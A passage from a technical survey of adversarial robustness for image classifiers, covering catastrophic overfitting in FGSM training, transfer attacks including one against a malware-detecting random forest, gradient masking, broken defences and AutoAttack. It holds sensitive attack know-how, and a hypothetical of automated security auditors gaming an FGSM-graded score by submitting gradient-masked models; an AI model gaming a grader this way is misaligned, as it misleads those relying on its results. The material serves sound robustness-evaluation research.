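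Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed step size. If every training example lies at the same distance from its original, the network can learn to classify correctly at that distance but misclassify points in between. They call this epsilon overfitting. Their collapsed network fits this description, with high accuracy at a step of 6/255 and low accuracy at 2/255. The bent curve in the two-class example shows the same pattern.

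Kurakin and colleagues had already found that a fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they varied it for every image. Their network still failed against the iterative attack, so varying the length of the step is not enough by itself, at least on ImageNet with Step-LL. Teymourian and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to limited variety in the step's direction, which may be why varying the length alone didn't help.

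Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which an attacker creates by training the network to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the image. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern typical of the correct class, and that the network processes this pattern along a separate internal pathway. Their collapsed CIFAR-10 network, trained at twice the usual budget, was 76.62% accurate under FGSM and 0.00% accurate under PGD-10.

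To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that rewards differences between each perturbation and the average for its class. With this term the network didn't collapse, and its final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99%. That supports the role of a class-specific pattern, although making perturbations more varied could also help for the reason Teymourian and colleagues give. The idea is harder to reconcile with their finding that the distributions of perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in the collapsed network, though they were clearly distinct in the stable one. Any class-specific trigger must then be a small component of the perturbation, hidden by much larger variation that the classes share.

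The backdoor account is close to label leaking, and it explains well why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. It explains less well why the ImageNet network trained on Step-LL showed gradient masking but no sign of a leak. A leaked label may make the collapse easier or more extreme without being necessary for it.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a random start. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed adding uniform noise to each training image before the gradient step and clipping the result to the L∞ ball after the step. R+FGSM also adds noise first, but it shortens the gradient step to keep the total perturbation inside the ball. The random start makes the training examples more varied, and clipping shortens many of the perturbations, which reduces the error of the linear approximation. A later method, N-FGSM, uses more noise and omits the clipping.

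Random starts are more likely to delay the collapse than to prevent it. Zhao and colleagues used random starts when they trained their network at 16/255, and it still collapsed in the 13th epoch.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly. It turns their cosine measure of linearity into a penalty on the training loss:

$$\lambda \, \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

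Here η is a random point in the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the bent two-class example, the gradient changes from +0.8 at the image to −0.8 at the end of the step, so the penalty would be large at many points. The penalty makes training require more computation, because it involves differentiating an expression that already contains gradients.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same architecture, data and schedule. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for AutoAttack.

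| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET (2025) | 56.0% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

GradAlign and N-FGSM do about equally well, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long. Results with random starts vary by far the most between runs in this table, which suggests that random starts work in some runs and not in others. LIET, which removes information about the label during training, comes within half a point of PGD training in little more than a third of the time. This is indirect evidence that leaked labels matter.

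Plain FGSM training does surprisingly well here, at 37.3%, even though its accuracy under PGD can fall to zero by the end of training. This is because Pan and Yao average the weights and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images. In Pan's runs, which used the same settings, the collapse came about a fifth of the way through training. The 37.3% therefore measures how much robustness one can save by monitoring FGSM training with PGD. Someone who monitored it with FGSM could easily keep a collapsed checkpoint instead.

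Two methods from 2026 monitor training for signs of the collapse and respond to it. SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, compares the gradients at the start and end of the step, allowing larger steps when they agree and shortening them when they don't. The comparison takes almost no extra computation because it is made during the weight update. SORA also draws a separate step size for each pixel, so the perturbations vary in direction as well as length. In one run of plain FGSM training, the agreement between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

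Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan also adds loss terms that keep the network's scores similar on the original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training.

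The result depends on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The reset also doesn't prevent the failure of plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.34%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

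### When single-step training is stable

Mądry and colleagues found that training with FGSM somewhat improved robustness to iterative attacks when ε was small, though not on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which is accurate enough at small ε for FGSM to find nearly the worst perturbation. Training on FGSM examples is then almost the same as training on PGD examples.

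The starting network also matters. Zhao and Bagchi found that fine-tuning already robust networks with FGSM was stable at moderate budgets. At those budgets, FGSM's changes to the inputs were similar to PGD's, so fine-tuning began with a good approximation to the stronger attack. Training only a new final layer also leaves little room to create the curvature that defeats FGSM, because the earlier layers stay fixed.

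This is good evidence that training on single-step examples doesn't always cause catastrophic overfitting, but it doesn't show that a particular fine-tuned model is safe from it. Pan's networks also looked stable for nearly twenty epochs, and FGSM approximates PGD less well at larger budgets. A researcher can fine-tune with FGSM to save time and still test the finished model with PGD, because evaluation takes far less computation than training.

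### What FGSM scores show about FGSM-trained models

Suppose security auditors, human or automated, must find a vulnerable image classifier and harden it, and are graded on the model's accuracy under FGSM. If an auditor also uses FGSM to harden the model, the score still provides limited evidence. A large rise in accuracy shows that the auditor ran some form of adversarial training and that it changed how the model responds to the attack. If accuracy stays low, the hardening has failed, since every successful FGSM example is a real error.

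A high score is very weak evidence of how robust the hardened model is. With the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, an auditor who chose FGSM training would score 95.1% and one who chose PGD training would score 56.1%, although only the PGD-trained network has any robustness. Auditors who could try several methods and submit the highest-scoring one would tend to select models with gradient masking.

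Comparing accuracy under FGSM with clean accuracy catches the most obvious cases of misleading FGSM results, because an attack that improves accuracy can't be working properly. It wouldn't catch the ImageNet network trained on Step-LL, whose accuracy under attack was a few points below its clean accuracy, as a robust network's might be. Testing at several step sizes up to ε can reveal epsilon overfitting, and a random first step sometimes reveals a distorted gradient.

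The most informative test to add is PGD at the same budget, with enough steps to cross the perturbation ball. Even that can overestimate robust accuracy. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD but 7.6% under AutoAttack.

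## Cases where the single-step attack does more damage

FGSM sometimes does more damage than an iterative attack. This can be a genuine result if the attacker computes the changes on one model and uses them against another. If both attacks run on the target model itself, the iterative attack has not worked properly.

### Why extra steps can weaken a transfer attack

An iterative attack follows the loss of its source model closely, including details that other models may not share. For example, the source model could have the two-feature loss used earlier, $a + b - 3ab$, and the target model the loss $a + b$. At ε = 0.5, FGSM moves to (0.5, 0.5), while PGD from a good starting point finds (0.5, −0.5), where the source loss is three times as high. On the target, FGSM's change gives a loss of 1 and PGD's gives 0, because PGD's higher loss on the source came from the term $-3ab$, which the target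 lacks.

PGD would still do more damage than FGSM on a target that shared more of the source model's curvature. If the target's loss is $a + b - c\,ab$, FGSM's perturbation gives a loss of $1 - c/4$ and PGD's gives $c/4$, so PGD is stronger when $c$ is greater than 2.

### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. Two were Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, one was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and one was an Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table averages their results over the four source networks and, for transfer, over all twelve pairs of different source and target networks.

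| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely class | over 99% | 12% | 31% |

The transfer rate is the share of images misclassified by the target, among those that the source network got right before the attack and wrong after it. FGSM leads BIM by 15 points on this measure, but the denominators differ because BIM fools the source on more images. The extra images are probably harder to attack. In the last column, which counts every image, FGSM leads by only 5 points. In one direction between the two Inception v3 copies, its lead is one point, 52% to 51%.

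The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who tries each example on a private model and sends only the successful ones, while the plain error rate is relevant if the attacker sends everything. FGSM's plain error rate is only slightly higher than BIM's, but the difference is probably real, since it grows under a stricter definition of error. If an answer counts as wrong only when the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones, the average error rates are 26% for FGSM and 17% for BIM.

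The attack aimed at the least likely class weakens the most when transferred to other networks. It fools the source network almost every time, but the other networks misclassify only 31% of its images, and an Inception v3 already misclassifies about 22% of unmodified ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, though they did not test this.

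They also saw a benefit for defenders. Their network trained on Step-LL had no defence against white-box iterative attacks, but those attacks transfer poorly, so an attacker without access to the network would have trouble using them. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this protection was weaker than it seemed, because such an attacker can transfer single-step examples instead. The trained network misclassified 22.0% of unmodified images, 26.6% of Step-LL examples computed on the network itself, and 36.3% of those computed on an undefended Inception v4. The transferred attack therefore added about three times as many errors as the white-box one.

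On an ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack is much stronger, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with 43.8% for the best transferred attack. The transferred attack is stronger on the adversarially trained network because of gradient masking, which makes that network's own gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples than another network's. Adding a random first step greatly strengthens the white-box attack on the adversarially trained network but weakens the transferred attack, lowering its error rate from 36.3% to 31.4%.

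Tramèr and colleagues also ran 20 transferred attacks, including PGD, and the trained network's worst error rate was 40.8%. The FGSM attacks were the strongest. Their defence trains a network partly on examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training can't distort. This lowered the worst transferred error rate to about 34%, but white-box iterative attacks still succeeded about as often as before.

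All these results concern plain iterative attacks. Later iterative attacks carry part of each step's direction over to the next (momentum) or randomly resize the image before computing each gradient, which makes the search depend less on the details of the source network. These attacks usually transfer better than FGSM, so FGSM's lead over BIM is a poor reason to prefer a single step for transfer attacks in general.

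### From a neural network to a random forest

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found a clearer advantage for FGSM when the source and target models were very different in kind. Their target was a random forest that detects malicious Windows programs. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which compares features with thresholds, so it has no useful gradient to follow. They trained a small neural network to imitate the forest's predictions, attacked that network, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the forest.

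FGSM did better than PGD at all eight budgets, five of which appear here. PGD took ten steps of ε/4. Each program was represented as a list of 30 numbers, such as its size and the average value of its bytes, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On 1,195 test programs, the forest was 88.2% accurate and the imitating network was 74.0% accurate.

| ε | FGSM success | PGD success | Gap in points | L2 length of PGD's changes relative to FGSM's |
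|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 4.3 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 9.2 | 78% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 9.2 | 78% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 7.5 | 77% |

The highest misclassification rates were 52.89% for FGSM, at ε = 0.15, and 45.19% for PGD, at ε = 0.20. Both include the 11.8% of programs that the forest misclassifies without any attack. At ε = 0.01, FGSM added only about 7 points to that baseline.

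PGD's steps add up to 2.5ε, enough to reach the ε limit, so step size doesn't explain its weaker results. But its changes were 16% to 23% shorter than FGSM's, probably because some features changed direction during the search and ended short of that limit. This matters for a random forest because its trees respond only when a feature crosses a threshold. Interpolating between FGSM's results to compare changes of equal length reduces the gap at ε = 0.10 from 9.2 points to about 3.5.

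Length can't fully explain FGSM's advantage, though. FGSM's changes at ε = 0.15 were slightly shorter than PGD's at ε = 0.20 but succeeded more often (52.9% against 45.2%), so their direction must have been more effective against the forest.

Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD overfitted to the neural network. That would be plausible if PGD had fooled the network more often than FGSM did, but their figures don't show this. Their transferability score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the network. Dividing the forest success rates by these scores gives a success rate on the network of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. A real attack is unlikely to do equally well with a budget twenty times as large, so they probably used one fixed number throughout. If so, the scores add no information beyond the success rates on the forest.

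They also report that FGSM's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.002), using a test that treats the eight budgets as separate observations. All eight used the same two models and the same programs, so the test provides little evidence about other pairs of models. Alevcan and colleagues changed the lists of numbers without turning them back into programs, so the experiment did not produce working malware.

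They recommend single-step attacks for large-scale tests of deployed detectors. But PGD also takes very little computation on a network this small, so an evaluator could run both and count a program as vulnerable if either attack succeeds.

### When a white-box iterative attack loses

In a white-box test, PGD searches a set of inputs that includes the one FGSM produces, so the worst case in that set is at least as bad as FGSM's result. FGSM can still do more damage on a few images because neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst case. If FGSM does more damage over a whole test set, the evaluator should fix the PGD attack before drawing any conclusion about the model.

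PGD's steps may be too small to reach the edge of the ball, as in the network-intrusion experiment by Rajhans and Khawarev, or so large that the attack jumps back and forth across it. The search may be stuck near a low local maximum of the loss. A bug in the code may also give the attack the wrong gradient.

Plotting the loss at every step helps tell these apart. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps or longer ones. If it jumps up and down, shorter steps may help. If it levels off early at a low value, the search is probably stuck, and new starting points may help. If it hardly changes, there may be a bug, or the model may have made the gradient useless.

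### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making gradients missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence has this problem:

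1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks, which don't use the target's gradients, do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker could run any black-box attack too, so the white-box attack must be missing something.
3. An attack with no limit on its changes doesn't succeed on every image. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
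4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the ball.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, shows the second sign. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so an attack has no ordinary gradient to follow. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box iterative attack designed for the encoding, at ε = 0.031. But examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy further, to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. A model trained with PGD but without the encoding kept 47%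 accuracy, so the encoding made the model less robust.

Other checks can show whether an attack is working properly. Doubling the number of steps should barely change the success rate; if it changes a lot, the attack had stopped too early. The attack should easily defeat the model without its defence, and if it fails there too, it is probably broken. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the evaluator fixes the random choices. Comparing attacks image by image also helps, because white-box PGD may have a higher average success rate than a black-box attack but still fail on many images where the black-box attack succeeds. Those images are a good place to look for the fault.

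### Sabre

Sabre is a defence meant to remove adversarial noise from an image before classification. IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the Sabre paper in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed out that the Sabre paper's own figures showed a problem with its tests.

One figure in the Sabre paper showed the defence with more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier can beat the 10% expected from guessing. Elsewhere the paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. Sabre's designers replied that the defence had removed noise from the images, making them easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

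The fault was in one line of the evaluation code, which replaced Sabre's processing step with an approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had used the same technique to attack thermometer encoding, where the true gradient was useless. Sabre's processing step did have a useful gradient, and the approximation kept the attack from using it. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting the line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

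According to Carlini, Sabre's designers said that their published code was incomplete and released a version with an extra rounding step that their paper had not described. They said the step was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini objected that if Sabre was insecure without the step, the paper should have described it.

The evaluation of the new version had the opposite fault: it left out the approximation, which it needed because rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient. Adding the approximation, again by changing one line, broke the defence. The designers then made much larger changes, but Carlini broke the third version by disabling a single line.

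Testing the attack with and without the approximation would have revealed the first two faults. A reviewer could have rejected the figure for ε = 0.5 even without the code. Carlini found a similar claim in a paper from the previous year's conference. That paper reported that attacks with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, even though pixel values range from 0 to 1.

### A defence that showed none of the signs

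The five signs can expose a faulty evaluation, but their absence doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence whose designers had checked for the signs and found none.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) introduced the defence, which adds fresh random noise inside the network, usually to the weights, every time the network runs. PGD training sets the amount of noise along with the weights. A small CIFAR-10 network with this noise was 45.9% accurate under PGD attack, compared with 39.1% for PGD training alone.

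When the designers switched the noise off after training, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, although clean accuracy barely changed. This gave them some reason to suspect that the noise was merely weakening the attack, but they rejected that explanation after checking the five signs. PGD did more damage than FGSM, and white-box attacks did more than transferred ones. The success rate rose with the budget and eventually reached 100%. The designers didn't test random guessing, but argued that it couldn't matter because gradient attacks found adversarial examples at larger budgets. They also increased PGD to 100 steps and found no further drop in accuracy after about 40.

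To counter the randomness, Popovic and colleagues computed the gradient several times at each step, with different noise each time, and used the average. They used 25 gradients per step for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, and five for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255 for networks with noise in the weights. Averaging makes no difference to a network without noise.

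| Network | Unmodified | FGSM, averaged | PGD-10 | PGD-10, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 with noise | 82.0% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 65.0% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| DeiT-S with noise | 68.8% | 41.6% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seems to make the ResNet-50 almost 10 points more robust under ordinary PGD, but under averaged PGD the noisy network is more than 6 points worse than the one without noise. All 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues trained did worse than their noise-free counterparts under averaged PGD. Testing only with averaged FGSM would not have revealed this for the transformer, because its noisy version still looks slightly better under that attack.

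A calculation shows why the list can miss this problem. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and noise adds random error with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the right sign about 63% of the time. Over ten steps, ignoring the edge of the ball, the pixel moves a net average of only 2.6 steps in the right direction. Averaging 25 gradients at each step reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, which makes the sign right about 95% of the time and raises the average net movement to about nine steps.

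The noise also weakens FGSM, which picks the wrong direction for 37% of such pixels, so PGD can remain the stronger attack. A larger budget still helps both. The list covers results that come in the wrong order, so it can miss noise that weakens the white-box attacks without changing their order. Transferred examples avoid the noisy gradients, but here they were weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at about 75% on a larger CIFAR-10 network.

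The counterexample combines experiments on different networks. The designers checked for the signs on CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, while Popovic and colleagues trained their own ImageNet networks with a faster method. Their experiments therefore didn't show that averaging gradients would defeat the designers' networks, though the drop when the designers switched off the noise suggests that it might. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks for any randomised defence, and warn that even this may not catch every case.

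## What PGD misses, and the stronger tests now used

PGD can miss adversarial examples even on a network without random noise, if the evaluator chooses poor settings or the cross-entropy loss steers the search in the wrong direction. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, now the standard test for image classifiers, to avoid the most common of these failures.

### Steps, step sizes and starts

An attack with too few steps may stop before it reaches an adversarial example, but adding steps helps only up to a point. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with very small steps, which gave no better result. The number of steps in an attack's name is therefore a poor guide to its strength. The shape of the loss curve is also a poor guide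 to robustness, since Durgule recorded similar average curves for networks with very different robust accuracy.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It first checks its progress after 22% of its steps, then at shrinking intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps, and a longer run spends longer exploring the ball with large steps.

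Auto-PGD is only modestly stronger than PGD with a well-chosen fixed step size. Doldo and colleagues found that it often did no better than fixed-step PGD on models from RobustBench, and sometimes did worse. Its main benefit is protecting evaluators from a bad choice of step size.

Restarts also help less if every run heads for the same wrong class, a problem described by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. Suppose a small change could make the classifier label a picture of a cat "bird", but the loss at first rises fastest towards "dog". PGD then moves towards "dog" and may reach the edge of the ball before the label changes. A random start sometimes sends the search towards "bird" instead, but the evaluator may need many starts to find one that does.

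Aiming each run at a different class is more reliable. Croce and Hein compared five random starts with one targeted run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave a lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. The four extra runs may account for some of the difference. On MNIST, targeting usually made the attack slightly weaker.

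### When large scores erase the gradient

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the scores 11 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −4 for "bird". The probability of "dog" is about $e^{-11}$, or 0.000017. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so it is tiny. Its size doesn't weaken FGSM or PGD, because they use only the gradient's signs.

Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 leaves the highest score highest for every input, so no prediction changes and the network is exactly as robust as before. But the margin between "cat" and "dog" is now 110, and the probability of "dog" is about $e^{-110}$, or $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$. This is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The same happens to "bird". Every term of the gradient contains one of these probabilities,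 so the whole gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and PGD stays at its starting point. Because the attack fails on nearly every image, the evaluator may conclude that the network is very robust.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, while the same method with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so their test had avoided the problem. But someone running PGD with its usual loss would have overestimated the accuracy under attack by almost 40 points.

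One solution is to maximise the margin loss, which compares the scores directly:

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. When the scores in the example grow tenfold, it goes from −11 to −110. Its gradient also grows tenfold but keeps the same signs, so PGD takes the same steps.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss whose value doesn't change either, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

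$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −11/15, or about −0.73, before the scaling and −110/150, the same value, after it. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong.

The table shows average robust accuracy over 43 models. The fixed-step column uses momentum and steps of ε/4, the settings that most often gave the lowest accuracy among the fixed-step versions.

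| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers average accuracy under attack by 4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed step size lowers it by 1 or 2. The margin loss and DLR give similar averages, but the margin loss has worse failures. On one model it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never left accuracy more than 5 points lower.

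### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of a margin loss can still point the wrong way. One part of the loss raises the wrong class's score and the other lowers the correct class's, and the two may require opposite changes to the input. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the part with the larger gradient can then lead the attack away from an adversarial example.

They illustrate this with a single feature. In a numerical version constructed here, let $t$ be the change to the feature, limited to between −2 and 2. The wrong class's score is $2 - 2t$. The correct class's score is $5 - 3t$ while $t$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and is flat beyond that, at 5.3 on the left and 4.7 on the right. At $t = 0$ the gradient of the margin loss is −2 + 3 = 1, so an attack with small steps moves right. The loss stops rising at $t = 0.1$, where the wrong class's score is still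 2.9 below the correct class's. But at $t = -2$ the wrong class scores 6 and the correct class 5.3, so an adversarial example exists. An attack that maximized only the wrong class's score would reach it directly. With one feature, a random start would often avoid the problem too, but in an image the same conflict can arise at thousands of pixels.

Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on several CIFAR-10 defences. On four of them, maximising only one part of the margin loss, the highest wrong score, lowered accuracy more than maximising the full loss. On a network with standard PGD training, it lowered accuracy less. Their attack therefore begins each restart with one of the loss's two parts, switching parts between restarts, and finishes with the full loss. On six of 17 adversarially trained models, it lowered accuracy by over 2 percentage points more than the best existing single attack did.

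They identify label smoothing as a major cause. This common technique trains the network to assign, say, 90% confidence to the correct class instead of 100%. These networks have no random or non-differentiable parts, and the usual checks for masked gradients don't detect the problem.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it withstands all of them.

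1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at a different wrong class.
3. **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, instead of the highest loss within the ball. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat, moves towards it, and keeps the search close to the original image. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. It also tries nine target classes.
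4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore work where a non-differentiable component has made the gradient useless.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In 48 cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The table shows six CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8/255.

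| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
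| Sensible adversarial training | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, bilateral training and sensible training all looked at least 10 points more robust than plain PGD training but turned out to be less robust. They are the four defences on which Ma and colleagues found that attacking one part of the margin loss worked better than attacking all of it. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy stayed within 4 points of the reported figures, so a better step size alone would not have revealed this weakness.

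No component is reliable on its own. FAB and Square Attack each left the network with Jacobian regularisation above 50% accuracy, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to about 2% or less. On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack was usually the strongest. It reduced one network's accuracy to 90.9%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 99.1%. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss failed least badly, trailing the best attack by at most 12 points on any model.

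For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. In their tests, seven of the nine reported accuracies fell by more than 10 points, one of them from 47.6% to 9.9%. Popovic and colleagues later applied gradient averaging to noisy networks.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Carlini and colleagues argue that even state-of-the-art attacks are not enough in their default form, because their designers tuned them against existing defences and they may fail against a new one. An evaluator should ask why a defence might stop the usual attacks, and then build an attack that avoids the obstacle, called an adaptive attack. The evaluator assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they test a cipher.

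AutoAttack's settings are also fixed in advance, and RobustBench lists several models for which a more specific attack lowered accuracy further. MeanSparse, for example, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding MeanSparse seemed to raise this to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust model. When evaluators replaced the operation with a smooth approximation for computing gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

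Another defence, Stable Neural ODE, adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original network. Adversarial examples computed on the original network lowered the new network's accuracy to 64.20%. In both cases, the addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack but did not.

Sometimes a stronger test only requires running the standard attacks for longer. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD.

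The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its default because adaptive evaluations are slow and impossible to standardise. To make AutoAttack's results more trustworthy, the benchmark excludes models with random components, zero gradients, or an optimisation loop that runs during classification. It also accepts better attacks from outside and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This is a reasonable compromise for comparing similar adversarially trained networks. A new kind of defence that scores well on AutoAttack still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

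Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, the model sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy for this certainty, reaching just 44.73%. The only evidence for the leading model's 73.71% accuracy under attack is that nobody has yet found a better attack.

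### Scores and gaps in current work

As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) set a record of 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for L∞ changes, with a one-billion-parameter model trained on about a billion images.

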